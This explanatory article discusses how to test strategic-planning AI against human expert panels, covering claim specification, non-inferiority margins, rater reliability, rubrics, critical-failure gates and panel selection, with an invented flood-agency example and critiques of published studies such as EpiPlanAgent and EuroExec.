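# Comparing AI planning systems with human expert panels: baselines, rating protocols and agreement between raters

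## What strategic-planning AI is and why its plans are hard to score

A strategic-planning AI proposes plans for reaching a goal under constraints and leaves the decision to a person. It takes in a briefing on the situation, resources and limits, and returns one or more courses of action, each a complete option for reaching the goal, with steps, timing and resources.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides the planning of a military operation into four steps: the staff analyse the mission, develop feasible courses of action, test them by wargaming and simulation, and choose one. An AI system can help with the first three steps, and in the systems covered here a human makes the final choice. Emergency managers and company boards follow much the same process, but less formally.

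M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that AI can now produce alternative courses of action at speeds and scales well beyond unaided people. Makers and buyers often also claim that these alternatives match or beat the plans of senior practitioners, but this is hard to check, mostly because nobody has a correct plan to compare them with.

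### Where such systems are in use

NATO's operational headquarters committed in April 2025 to using the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, for military planning, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO's description, quoted by DefenseScoop, lists planning and faster decisions among the system's uses and large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) among its tools. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) says the system reached that status on 22 June 2026. By late November everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, had access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026).

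Maven is more a platform than a planner. It connects command systems and lets staff run various AI models on shared data. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025. "Full operating capability" means only that the system met the command's requirements, and NATO's announcement does not compare plans made with Maven to plans made without it. In the slide presentation *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave (2026), the Maven lead at NATO's military headquarters, describes how generative AI could stress-test a course of action against millions of extreme scenarios, where an analyst today types in a few. The slides give no measured gain. Comparisons of plans made with and without AI are scarce for military systems generally.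 Park and colleagues blame secrecy and commercial restrictions for the shortage of public evaluations. The US Air Force's planning experiments are a partial exception.

Public health offers a case with numbers. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiPlanAgent*, describe a prototype from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. The system reads a short outbreak report, identifies which of eight diseases it concerns, retrieves the official response actions for that disease, and writes a task list with a responsible body and a deadline for each action. In a test with 25 professionals and 16 scenarios, lists made with the system contained 82.4% of the actions that national guidelines require, against 68.7% for lists made by hand. Average time fell from 24.5 minutes to 1.5. (That is a saving of 93.9%, the figure in the abstract; the paper's conclusion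 says 61.8%.)

Executives ask AI systems for plans too. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 business experts write 413 questions from cases they had worked on, then gave the questions to six leading models. Raters judged each answer with a rubric, which scores a set of quality dimensions on the same scales for every problem, and a checklist of specific things that a good plan for that problem must contain or avoid. An answer counted as a solution if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model solved 56.9% of the questions. Human experts, who answered 33 of them, solved 92.4%.

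AI assistance won in the Shanghai study, while unaided humans won by a wide margin in the European one. However, the studies differed in their tasks, human baselines and scoring criteria. The Shanghai professionals followed their usual procedures and took under half an hour on average, whereas the European experts wrote what the study calls an ideal response to questions they had set themselves. The Shanghai study scored coverage of official guidelines, and the European study used a mixture of expert opinion and custom requirements. Readers therefore cannot tell from the headline results alone how much of the contrast comes from the AI systems.

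### Why a plan has no answer key

A planning problem is one scenario, with its briefing and constraints, for which humans and the AI each write a plan. It resembles an exam question, except that several different answers may deserve full marks. If a flood is coming, one competent planner might evacuate early and accept that the alarm may prove false, while another might reinforce the levee and keep the buses in reserve. Arnal and colleagues say that executive decisions have no single perfect answer, but that there is a professional standard and practitioners can tell when an answer meets it.

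The agency learns little by waiting to see which plan works, because it carries out only one of them. If it evacuates the town and the levee holds, it never learns how the other plan would have gone. It usually can't try the other plan afterwards either, because strategic decisions are often irreversible, as Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) note about business decisions in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*.

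Luck also makes plans hard to score. Suppose that one plan would protect a town in 90% of floods and a rival plan in 70%, and that two similar towns each try a different one, in separate floods. There is a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.7 plus 0.1 × 0.3) that both plans succeed or both fail, which would not separate them, and a 7% chance (0.1 × 0.7) that only the worse plan succeeds. Despite the large gap between the plans, there is only a 27% chance that the better one succeeds and the other fails. Miller (2020), writing about military strategy, points out that good strategies can fail and bad ones can succeed. In business, results may also take years, and Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, list delayed and noisy feedback among the things that make strategic decisions hard.

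Plans are harder to score when they face an enemy or a competitor, because opponents respond to the plan and one that beats one opponent may lose to another. Some writers doubt that effective strategy in war is possible at all. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, the political scientist Richard Betts answered ten such critiques but still rated the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully as weak at best.

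Friedman and Zeckhauser (2024), in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, reply that researchers can judge at least one part of the skill objectively. They call this part relative foresight, meaning how well decision-makers anticipated the consequences of their choices compared with people who had similar information but different views. They apply the test to two of Barack Obama's decisions, the troop surge in Afghanistan and the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The standard is useful, but it requires a past decision with visible consequences, which a buyer who must decide this year whether to trust a planning system does not have. There are other ways to observe or simulate results.

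Researchers therefore use expert judgement in place of the result. Csaszar and colleagues took business plans submitted to a European startup accelerator, had an early language model write its own versions, and measured investors' interest. The AI versions drew at least as much interest as plans from entrepreneurs whom the accelerator had admitted. Doshi and colleagues compared AI rankings of business models with rankings by human experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) makes the substitution most explicit. In that study, 25 machine-learning experts compared pairs of AI-written research plans and were asked, among other questions, which plan would lead to better research outcomes "if implemented to the word". Their answers are forecasts, which may be very good, but their value depends on who makes them and under what conditions.

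### Writing plans and rating plans

Experts do two jobs in a test of this kind. Baseline planners are human practitioners who write plans to compare with the AI's, and their measured performance under stated conditions is the human baseline. Raters score or rank the plans. They may use a rubric, a checklist or pairwise comparisons, in which a rater decides which of two plans for the same problem is better or calls a tie.

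The same person should not both write and rate plans for the same problem. A planner will recognise her own plan among those she rates, which defeats blinding, the practice of keeping raters from knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a plan. Even if her plan is removed, her scores will partly measure how far each plan is from her own opinion. For example, if she has concluded that early evacuation is right in a flood scenario, a plan that holds the levee will look to her like a mistake. This bias can also favour the AI if its plan happens to resemble hers.

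Mao and colleagues mixed the roles. Three public health experts scored the task lists, and for some scenarios the same panel wrote the reference sections with which the study compared the AI's text. For the completeness scores this matters less, since the checklist came from national guidelines. The other result, a correlation of 0.92 between the scores of AI-written and expert-written sections, is harder to interpret, because the people who set the standard also sat on the rating panel. (A correlation is also weak evidence of equal quality. It would still be 0.92 if every AI section had scored ten points lower.)

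Arnal and colleagues separated writing from rating more fully. Their experts came from one pool, but two independent experts rated each human answer blind, as though it came from a seventh model. However, the people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they were unlikely to forget the five to ten requirements they had just listed. That probably explains some of the gap in checklist scores, which were 94.9% for the humans and 61.9% for the best model. The preference rankings are less affected by this overlap, and even there the human answer came first 74% of the time, so the human lead does not seem to come only from the checklist. Still, it is better if the people who write the checklists write none of the plans.

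Raters should also have no stake in the product. *BizSage* (2026), which presents an AI system for business research, used five raters with doctoral-level training who had not helped build it. The raters saw anonymised outputs in random order.

### Reliability and validity

Expert judges' scores can be unreliable, or they can lack validity. At a village cake competition, three judges might taste the same sponge and give it 9, 6 and 3. Their scores are unreliable because the result depends on which judge the baker gets. If the organisers put the cakes behind glass the next year, the judges can go only by the icing, and they might agree almost perfectly. Their scores would then be reliable but have little validity as a measure of how good the cakes are to eat.

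Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters' scores for the same plans agree, after accounting for chance or the spread of scores. Validity is whether those scores measure what they are meant to measure, in this case the quality of the plans.

Using senior raters does not guarantee reliable scores. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts scored the same material, and the average rank correlation across all 120 pairs of experts was 0.158, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Raters in *BizSage* agreed much more closely, though on a different task and measured with a different statistic, so low agreement is not inevitable.

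Scores can be consistent without being valid. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) automatically scores AI-generated plans on 150 templated scenarios. Anyone can inspect and repeat the measurement, but the paper warns against treating its metrics as evidence that a plan is correct or operationally useful, since they may not match expert judgment. Human ratings can have the same problem. Arnal and colleagues found that language models generally did better on structure and communication than on reasoning, so raters swayed by good prose could agree closely with one another and still overrate the AI.

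### The flood agency: a running example

The calculations from here on use an invented case. A regional flood agency is considering buying a strategic-planning AI. The vendor says the AI's plans are as good as those of the agency's senior planners, and the agency decides to test this claim.

The agency prepares 40 planning problems. In one of them, a river will crest in 36 hours above a town with a hospital, a single road out and two pumping crews. Twenty senior planners each write plans for four different problems, so that every problem gets plans from two people. The AI also writes two plans per problem. The agency can then see how much two good planners differ on the same problem and how much the AI's plans vary between attempts. Without knowing this variation, it would find a difference between a human plan and an AI plan hard to interpret.

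Twelve experts who wrote none of the plans act as raters. For each problem, three of them see all four plans. They can either give each plan a rubric score, averaged over the rubric's dimensions, or compare each human plan with each AI plan.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human plans | 20 planners × 4 plans | 80 |
| AI plans | 40 problems × 2 plans | 80 |
| Problems per rater | 40 problems × 3 raters ÷ 12 | 10 (40 plans) |
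| Rubric scores | 160 plans × 3 raters | 480 |
| Pairwise comparisons, human against AI | 40 problems × 4 pairs × 3 raters | 480 |

The two totals of 480 happen to match because two human plans and two AI plans give a rater four plans to score and four human–AI pairs to compare. With three plans from each side, a rater would have six plans to score but nine pairs to compare.

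## Deciding what to claim and what to measure

The flood agency can't test the vendor's claim that its AI is "as good as your senior planners" until the claim specifies which version of the AI, which floods, how long the planners get, who judges the plans, and how much worse the AI's plans can be and still count as "as good". The agency should settle all this in writing before anyone drafts a plan, so that nobody can choose the terms afterwards to suit the result.

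A testable version might read: "Version 4 of the system, given the agency's standard briefing and no human editing, writes plans for river floods in this region. Expert raters who do not know who wrote each plan score these as highly as plans by the agency's senior planners, who each work alone from the same briefing for up to four hours." This specifies the AI set-up, the human planners, the problems, the conditions and the measure. Changing any of these makes it a different claim, which the existing evidence may not support.

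The evaluation of EpiPlanAgent, the outbreak-planning system from Shanghai, is a good one to practise on. Its headline result is 82.4% completeness with the system against 68.7% by hand. Professionals operated the system during the test, so the 82.4% reflects people and software together and doesn't show that an AI alone outperformed experienced planners. It was also measured after the system had revised its first task list in response to what Mao and colleagues describe as simulated expert feedback. First drafts scored 78.0%. The paper mentions no second attempt for the manual lists, so 4.4 points of the 13.7-point gap, nearly a third, appeared only after feedback that the manual planners apparently didn't get.

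The human participants were eight senior, nine intermediate and eight junior professionals. Mao and colleagues break down the system's results by seniority (83.5%, 82.0% and 81.7%) and interpret the narrow spread as a sign that the system evens out quality. They give no such breakdown for the manual lists, so a reader can't tell whether the spread was wider without the system, or how well the seniors did by hand. They also say they randomly assigned participants to one method or the other, yet the breakdown for the system covers all 25. The 16 scenarios covered only diseases whose official guidance the system already held, and the researchers list new pathogens as a limitation.

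This study therefore supports a fairly narrow claim. Professionals of mixed seniority who used EpiPlanAgent, with a round of simulated feedback, listed more of the actions that guidelines require for eight familiar diseases than professionals working by hand. A health department could reasonably be interested in the system on that basis, but it would have no evidence yet about senior officials or unfamiliar outbreaks.

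The claim should also state how many attempts each side gets. If the AI and the humans were equally skilled, the better of two AI plans would still beat a single human plan two times in three, because the AI had two chances to produce the best plan. The flood agency's AI writes two plans per problem, and the vendor may suggest counting only the better one, since a user could always ask twice. If the agency wants to test that way of using the AI, it has to specify who picks between the plans and let the humans draft twice as well.

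### Better, equivalent or no worse

"As good as" is also statistically ambiguous. A superiority claim is that the AI's plans are better on average than the panel's. An equivalence claim is that the two averages differ by less than a stated margin in either direction. A non-inferiority claim is that the AI's plans are, on average, worse by no more than the margin, and they may be better.

Non-inferiority suits most buyers. If the AI drafts in minutes a plan that takes a human planner an afternoon, the agency may be content with about the same quality. Equivalence is the right claim when a difference in either direction would cause trouble, for example if the agency wanted to use AI plans in place of human ones in training exercises and needed them to be typical. A vendor needs to show superiority if its selling point is that the plans are better.

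A test that "found no significant difference" doesn't establish any of these claims, because a comparison of six plans with six others will rarely show a significant difference even when the true difference is large. The agency has to look at the confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that are plausible given the data. The table gives five possible results for the AI's average rubric score minus the humans', on a scale from 1 to 5, with a margin of 0.2.

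| 95% confidence interval | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 to +0.35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.10 to +0.30 | No | Yes | No |
| −0.15 to +0.12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.18 to −0.04 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.35 to +0.25 | No | No | No |

With an interval of −0.18 to −0.04, the AI is measurably worse than the humans but still passes, because the agency decided beforehand that a loss of this size was tolerable. With an interval of −0.35 to +0.25, the agency has learned very little and should report that the test was too small. If the agency had set the margin at 0.4, this second result would have counted as a success for the vendor. The margin therefore needs to be justified by people who have not seen the scores.

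The flood agency could derive its margin of 0.2 from past exercises. Suppose its senior planners averaged 3.8 on the rubric and their deputies 3.4, so that seniority is worth about 0.4 points. If the margin were 0.4, an AI no better than a deputy could pass as equal to a senior planner. The agency therefore allows the AI to lose at most half of that advantage, or 0.2. Drug trials use similar reasoning when they require a new drug to keep part of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo.

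The agency should then work out what the margin would mean for the plans themselves. Its rubric has five dimensions, so a difference of 0.2 in the average score is equivalent to one point on one dimension in every plan. If the duty officers wouldn't accept plans that were always one point weaker on timing, the margin is too wide, and the agency should narrow it even though the test will then need more plans.

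The agency should also keep comparing new versions of the AI with people. If version 4 can be up to 0.2 below the senior planners, version 5 up to 0.2 below version 4, and version 6 up to 0.2 below version 5, then version 6 could be 0.6 below the senior planners even though every version passed its test.

### What each measure leaves out

Speed is the easiest thing to measure and often the most impressive. Mao and colleagues report 1.5 minutes with the system, against 24.5 by hand, but the 1.5 is the average for the second round. The first round took 1.8 minutes, so the 1.5 can hardly include it. If a final list needs both rounds, the total is 3.3 minutes, which is still a saving of 87%. A more important omission is that the paper gives no figure for checking time. If an official needs 15 minutes longer to verify a list from the system than one she wrote herself, the saving shrinks from about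 21 minutes to about six.

The number of options is almost as easy to count, but the count is meaningful only after raters have removed duplicates and unworkable options. A planner who can see ten courses of action instead of three may well choose better. However, the ten could be the same plan with different start times, and reading them all takes time during a flood.

Completeness is closer to quality, but EpiPlanAgent had an advantage on it. The final instruction to the language model is to select tasks from a library of official actions, and that library draws partly on the national guidelines behind the scoring checklist. This design is legitimate and useful in an outbreak, because it gets the official actions onto a page within minutes, but it makes the score largely a measure of retrieval. As the paper describes the formula, it also does not penalize useless actions, bad sequencing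 or wrong deadlines, so a list of every action in the library could score close to 100%.

The paper's own example shows where judgement is needed. A student had caught dengue fever, and the system's first list had 13 tasks, including getting a team on site within two hours and mosquito samples within 48. Field results then showed that the student had not left the city in the two weeks before falling ill, and that mosquitoes were unusually dense around the company where she was an intern. The second list had five tasks, including a closer investigation of where mosquitoes had bitten her and 14 days of observation for people with the same exposure. An experienced epidemiologist would care whether those five tasks are the right response to that evidence, which a count of standard actions hardly measures.

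Resemblance to an expert's plan looks like a way to capture such judgement, but a good plan may differ from the expert's. The flood agency could at least measure how much two senior planners' plans for the same problem overlap. If they share 60% of their steps, an AI plan that shares 55% with either of them is about as close as a colleague's. The Shanghai study's correlation of 0.92 is no such measure of overlap, since it compares scores, and two sets of scores can rise and fall together just because guidelines are fuller for some diseases than others. (Lists made with the system scored 85.1% for COVID-19 and 79.8% for hand, foot and mouth disease.)

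User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In a survey after the test, 91.5% of participants rated the system very or extremely helpful. No whole number of people out of 25 makes 91.5%, so the figure presumably pools several questions. The participants also knew what they were rating, and a tool that replaces 25 minutes of tedious searching will please people whether or not its lists are better. A preference between two anonymous plans is better evidence because the rater judges only the plans.

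The remaining measures are rubric scores, blind preferences and critical failures. Rubric scores and preferences cover the whole plan but depend on the raters' taste. A count of critical failures identifies disastrous plans but doesn't distinguish a passable plan from an excellent one. Showing that any of these measures predicts what would happen in a real flood requires separate evidence about outcomes.

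### One experiment, two winners

The choice of measure can decide whether people or an AI system score higher. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 at finding a past case that fits a new problem, a task strategists often face. The study used GPT-4 as of September 2024, which is several generations behind current systems, so the scores are out of date, but the way they differed between measures is still instructive.

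Every participant read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour with several weak beams from different angles, which add up to a full dose only where they meet. In the other, shipwrecked sailors praise dolphins for nudging them ashore, but nobody hears from the sailors the dolphins nudged out to sea. Each participant then tried to solve one of two business problems. In the problem that matched the tumour story, a factory needs supplies that neither road nor rail can carry alone. In the one that matched the dolphin story, a voluntary training pilot is praised by those who finished it but fails when extended across the company. After the participant's first attempt, the researchers hinted that one of the stories could help and asked again. They recorded the solution and which story the participant claimed to have used.

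The table gives the results after the hint. Recall is how often participants claimed the right story when it applied. Precision is how often a claimed story was the right one. F1 combines the two, and accuracy is the share of correct decisions among all decisions to claim or not claim a story.

| Measure (beam story; dolphin story) | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 100%; 100% | 9%; 37% |
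| Recall | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.26; 0.39 |
| Precision | 0.52; 0.50 | 0.67; 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.68; 0.67 | 0.38; 0.51 |
| Accuracy | 0.53; 0.50 | 0.57; 0.63 |

The rows for problems solved, recall and F1 favour GPT-4, while those for precision and accuracy do not, so a vendor and a sceptic could each support their case with true figures. The results differ because GPT-4 claimed a story at 59 of its 60 chances, across 30 runs with two stories each. A rule of always naming both stories would score 1.00 on recall, 0.50 on precision and 0.67 on F1. GPT-4's lead on F1 is therefore no evidence that it could tell a good analogy from a bad one.

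Before the hint, 14 of GPT-4's 15 solutions to the training problem contained the right idea, that the pilot had heard only from those who stayed, according to Puranam and colleagues' own coding. But none of its answers included a claim to have used either story, so its recall was zero, and they conclude that it failed to apply analogies without a hint. Perhaps GPT-4 could already recognise survivorship bias without the dolphin story. Either way, a claim to have used a story is a poor measure of whether the solution contains the right idea.

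The human participants were 199 business-school students. Puranam and colleagues call them strategy novices when listing the study's limitations, but refer to "human strategists" in the conclusion. A buyer who read only the conclusion would think the baseline was experienced strategists.

They do sensibly advise choosing between such measures by asking which error does more harm. In a fast-moving crisis, missing an idea may do more harm than following a few false leads, so recall should weigh more. Before a large investment that nobody can reverse, a false lead is the greater danger. If the flood agency's duty officers will use the AI as a source of ideas, it matters most whether a good option is somewhere in the output. If they will carry out the plan it puts first, the other options hardly matter. The agency should name one primary measure on this basis before it sees any scores and report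 the rest as secondary, because testing several measures and keeping the best one requires a statistical correction.

### Five tests from military planning

An agency doesn't have to invent its quality criteria from nothing. The 2020 edition of the US joint planning manual, Joint Publication 5-0, had staffs put each course of action through five tests, which carry over to floods quite easily:

- Adequate: would it achieve the goal within the decision-maker's guidance? A plan that keeps the shops dry and cuts off the hospital would not.
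- Feasible: can the agency do it with the time, space and resources it has? A plan for three pumping crews fails when there are two.
- Acceptable: is the result worth the cost and risk? Flooding forty homes to save a car park is not.
- Distinguishable: does it differ in substance from the other options? Three evacuations by the same road, an hour apart, are one option.
- Complete: does it set out who does what, where, when, how and why? A plan that orders an evacuation and names nobody to drive the buses does not.

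A new edition of the manual replaced this one on 1 July 2025. Military courses still seem to teach the tests. Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), for a US Air Force course that assigns the new edition, has students check courses of action for "acceptability, suitability, distinguishability, feasibility, and completeness", with "suitability" replacing adequacy. But that lesson follows the Air Force's own planning manual, so the 2025 edition is the source for the exact joint wording.

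The tests differ in how much they depend on opinion. Raters can check feasibility and completeness largely against the briefing, by counting crews and looking for names and times. To judge adequacy, they have to forecast how the plan would turn out. Acceptability depends on whose losses count, so two raters may disagree about it even if both have read the plan correctly. The agency should therefore state its priorities in the briefing. Distinguishability applies only to a set of options, so it matters if the agency is buying a system to offer choices.

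The order of the course is also useful. In the wargaming lesson, students at Air Command and Staff College check that their options are valid by playing through each one as action, reaction and counteraction. They don't compare the options until the next lesson, when they use criteria that the commander has approved. An option that can't work should never reach the comparison, however well it might do on those criteria. The agency can use the five tests to decide which plans to compare, but it still needs an instrument to measure which of the valid plans is better.

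### Rubric, checklist or pairwise comparison

Scoring a plan on each dimension of a rubric can show where it is strong or weak. The flood agency's rubric covers grasp of the situation, use of resources, timing, communication and fallback options. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* gave 30 business scenarios to four AI models and scored their advice on agreement, actionability, justification and adherence to constraints. The advice improved when people first cleared up the ambiguities in a request, and adherence to constraints improved most. A vote on which answer was better would have shown that the advice improved, but not on which dimensions.

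Raters using the same rubric may disagree about what "4 for timing" means. Written anchors help. The agency might give a 5 when every step finishes with time to spare, a 3 when the steps fit but leave no slack, and a 1 when a vital step comes too late. Even with anchors, a system can gain points by writing smoothly and using the rubric's words as headings. A vendor who has seen the rubric can instruct the AI to do both, so either both sides should see it or neither should.

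A checklist measures the share of required items that a plan contains. Raters need less judgement to apply it, and the result is easy to explain, for example that a plan left out the pharmacy. But someone has to write a separate list for each of the 40 problems. A plan can also score well by mentioning everything. The agency can prevent this by counting an item only when the plan gives it a time, a place and a crew, including some items that a good plan must avoid, and limiting the length of plans. A checklist also gives no credit for good ideas that its author didn't think of, which is a serious drawback if the agency hopes the AI will propose things the planners don't.

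Most people find it easier to compare two plans than to choose between a 3 and a 4, and a harsh rater and a lenient one can still pick the same plan. Comparisons yield a win rate, and the agency could set a margin for that too, for example that the AI must win at least 45% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. But a win rate is only relative, so if the human planners were rushed, the AI can win most comparisons with mediocre plans. A win rate also does not record the size of each win, so an AI whose plans are slightly clearer on nine problems and lethal on the tenth has a win rate of 90%. Length, tidy formatting and a confident tone may also sway a rater who has to choose quickly.

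Since these weaknesses differ, the instruments can be used to check one another. The flood agency makes the rubric score its primary measure, because its margin is in rubric points, but it also has the raters compare pairs. If the AI scores higher on the rubric but loses the comparisons, the raters are probably considering something that the rubric's five dimensions leave out, and the agency should ask them what it is.

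### A gate for critical failures

All three instruments share a fault, because each lets good marks in one area make up for a disaster in another. Take the town with the hospital and the single road out, where the river will crest in 36 hours, and suppose the briefing also says that water will cover the road from hour 28. The AI's plan is clear, thrifty and full of fallback options, but it moves the hospital's patients out by that road at hour 30. The human plan is plainer and moves them at hour 12.

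| Dimension | AI plan | Human plan |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp of the situation | 5 | 4 |
| Use of resources | 5 | 4 |
| Timing | 1 | 4 |
| Communication | 5 | 3 |
| Fallback options | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Critical failure? | Yes: fails | No: passes |

The AI plan has the higher average, even though the rater noticed the mistake and gave the lowest possible mark for timing. With five equally weighted dimensions, one dimension can lower the average by at most 0.8 points. A pass-or-fail gate reverses the result because it rejects any plan with a critical failure, regardless of its other marks.

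If the agency tripled the weight on timing, the human plan, which is the right one in this case, would score higher, at about 3.9 against 3.3 for the AI plan. But the next dangerous mistake may be about resources or whom to warn, and the agency can't triple the weight on everything. It would have to know in advance which dimension the dangerous mistakes will fall under.

The same reversal can happen to the whole test. Suppose the AI's 80 plans average 4.0 and the humans' 80 plans average 3.8, with a confidence interval for the difference of +0.05 to +0.35. On scores alone, the AI is superior. But 12 of its plans contain a critical failure (15%), against three of the human plans (3.75%). If the agency ruled beforehand that the AI's failure rate could exceed the humans' by at most five percentage points, the AI fails the test, because the gap is 11.25 points. The claim then requires both an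 acceptable failure rate and an acceptable score, and a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on the other. The agency also shouldn't drop the failed plans and average the rest, because if the AI fails mostly on the hardest problems, it would be scored on an easier set than the humans were.

Existing studies often lack such a gate. The Shanghai paper reports no count of dangerous errors. In the European study of executive questions, an answer could miss any two in five of the checklist requirements and still count as a solution.

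The list of critical failures has to be written before the plans are. It should be short and specific, with items such as sending people along a flooded road, using a crew in two places at once, or leaving the hospital without power. If the list includes every serious flaw, most plans fail and the gate no longer distinguishes between them. A plan that says to "evacuate vulnerable residents in good time" can't get the hour wrong, because it doesn't give one. Under the test for completeness, the agency should therefore treat a missing time or place for a vital step as a failure too.

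The agency also has to decide how many raters must spot a failure for it to count. Suppose each of the three raters catches a given mistake 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority will catch it 78% of the time, and at least one rater will catch it 97% of the time. Since most of these mistakes are matters of fact, one flag should be enough to have a plan checked against the briefing, and the check can clear the plan if the rater was wrong. The same rule must apply to the human plans.

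Some critical failures are trivial to repair, and whether a gate should reject a plan for one of them depends on the claim being tested. If the AI wrote hour 30 where the rest of its plan implies hour 20, a duty officer would correct it in seconds, so rejecting the whole plan seems harsh. But the agency claimed "no human editing", and under that claim the plan fails. If the agency intends to have an officer review every plan, it should test that arrangement with a real officer and a realistic amount of time, and count the failures that remain after the review.

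## Choosing the human planners and matching their conditions

The flood agency has promised to compare the AI with its "senior planners", each working alone from the same briefing for up to four hours. It still has to decide who counts as a senior planner, which of them take part, and what tools and materials they can use. These decisions can affect the result as much as the quality of the AI's plans does. An AI that averages 4.0 on the rubric would score higher than planners who average 3.8 but lower than planners who average 4.3. The agency might get either planner average from the same office by picking different people or taking away their river models.

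Few published studies give enough detail for a reader to check these decisions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from AI evaluations more generally and also found shortcomings in their methods.

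### Who should be on the panel

The panel should be a sample of the people the claim is about, and the vendor should have no say in who is chosen. If the agency employs 60 senior planners, the cleanest method is to draw 20 at random and pay them for their time. If it asks for volunteers instead, it will get planners who are less busy than the rest, keener on AI, or keener to see it fail. Nobody can predict which way this would push the scores, so the agency should at least report how many people it asked and how many declined.

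Studies usually describe experience in years. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience. But a planner with 15 years at the agency, spent mostly on budgets for flood walls, may have written only two evacuation plans, while a colleague with six years' service has written thirty. The agency would do better to require that planners have planned for a minimum number of floods, say five in the past ten years, and to report their years of service as well.

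That experience also has to fit the problems. If half of the 40 problems involved dam failures, which nobody in the office has faced, the human scores would mostly reflect how planners cope with something new. The US Air Force's planning experiments, which gave people unfamiliar tasks, raise the same difficulty. Testing on dam failures is fair if the agency wants the AI for them, but outperforming the planners there wouldn't show that the AI could do so on river floods, where the planners are at their best.

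Pay and incentives affect how hard people try. A planner writing her fourth unpaid plan after a day's work is unlikely to do her best, whereas the AI doesn't get tired. The agency should pay planners their normal hourly rate and could add a prize for the plans that raters score highest. It should not pay a bonus for each finished plan, because that would encourage planners to rush.

### The average planner, the best planner and the team

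Even with a fixed panel, the agency can compare the AI with several human scores. Suppose the AI averages 4.0 on any set of problems and the 20 planners average 3.8. Also suppose the planners differ in skill, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.15 points. Each planner's scores also vary from plan to plan, typically by 0.4 points around her usual level, because some problems suit her better than others and some days go badly.

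Each planner writes only four plans, so luck moves her average by about 0.2 (0.4 ÷ √4). Skill and luck together give the 20 averages a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest of 20 such averages is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, at 4.27, which is well above the AI's score. Skill accounts for only 36% of the variation in these averages (0.15² ÷ 0.25²), so the same planner would probably average only about 3.97 on new problems.

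| Human score | Average | AI minus humans |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 planners | 3.80 | +0.20 |
| The better of the two human plans for each problem | 4.04 | −0.04 |
| The top planner, on the four plans that put her top | 4.27 | −0.27 |
| The same planner, on new problems | 3.97 | +0.03 |
| A team of four writing one plan together (assumed) | 4.10 | −0.10 |

The agency's claim is about a typical senior planner, so the agency needs the first row. If the agency wants to compare the AI with its best planner, it has to identify her on one set of problems and score her on another. The second row assumes that someone always picks the better of two human plans, which a duty officer in a hurry won't have time to do.

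The team's score is a guess, and the agency could only find the real figure by having teams write plans. It can't work the figure out from the individual plans, because plans can't be averaged. A compromise between evacuating at once and holding the levee could leave half the town at home behind a levee that is only partly defended. Averaging can fail even with numerical estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert who puts a quantity between 0 and 1 and another who puts it between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely.

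Team plans also take more staff time. With a limit of four hours per plan, the 80 individual plans take at most 320 person-hours, while having a team of four plan for each of the 40 problems would take up to 640. The agency could give teams only ten of the problems, which would take up to 160 person-hours, and compare the AI with the teams on those ten. But if a staff team handles every real flood, the team is the baseline that matters most to a buyer, and showing that the AI beats people working alone isn't enough to decide the purchase.

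### Whether status shows skill

Reputation may be a poor guide for an agency that wants its best planners on the panel. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that they did worse than simple statistical rules that extend past trends, and that the experts most in demand with the media were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. However, political forecasters get slow and ambiguous feedback, while a flood planner finds out within days whether a road flooded. Tetlock's results are a good reason to check whether senior planners are better than junior ones, but they don't prove that senior planners are no better.

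Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, studied scientists and other professionals in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. At six workshops, 123 of them introduced themselves, rated their own and one another's expertise from 0 to 10, and privately estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions from their field. Most then discussed the estimates as a group, and everyone answered again in private.

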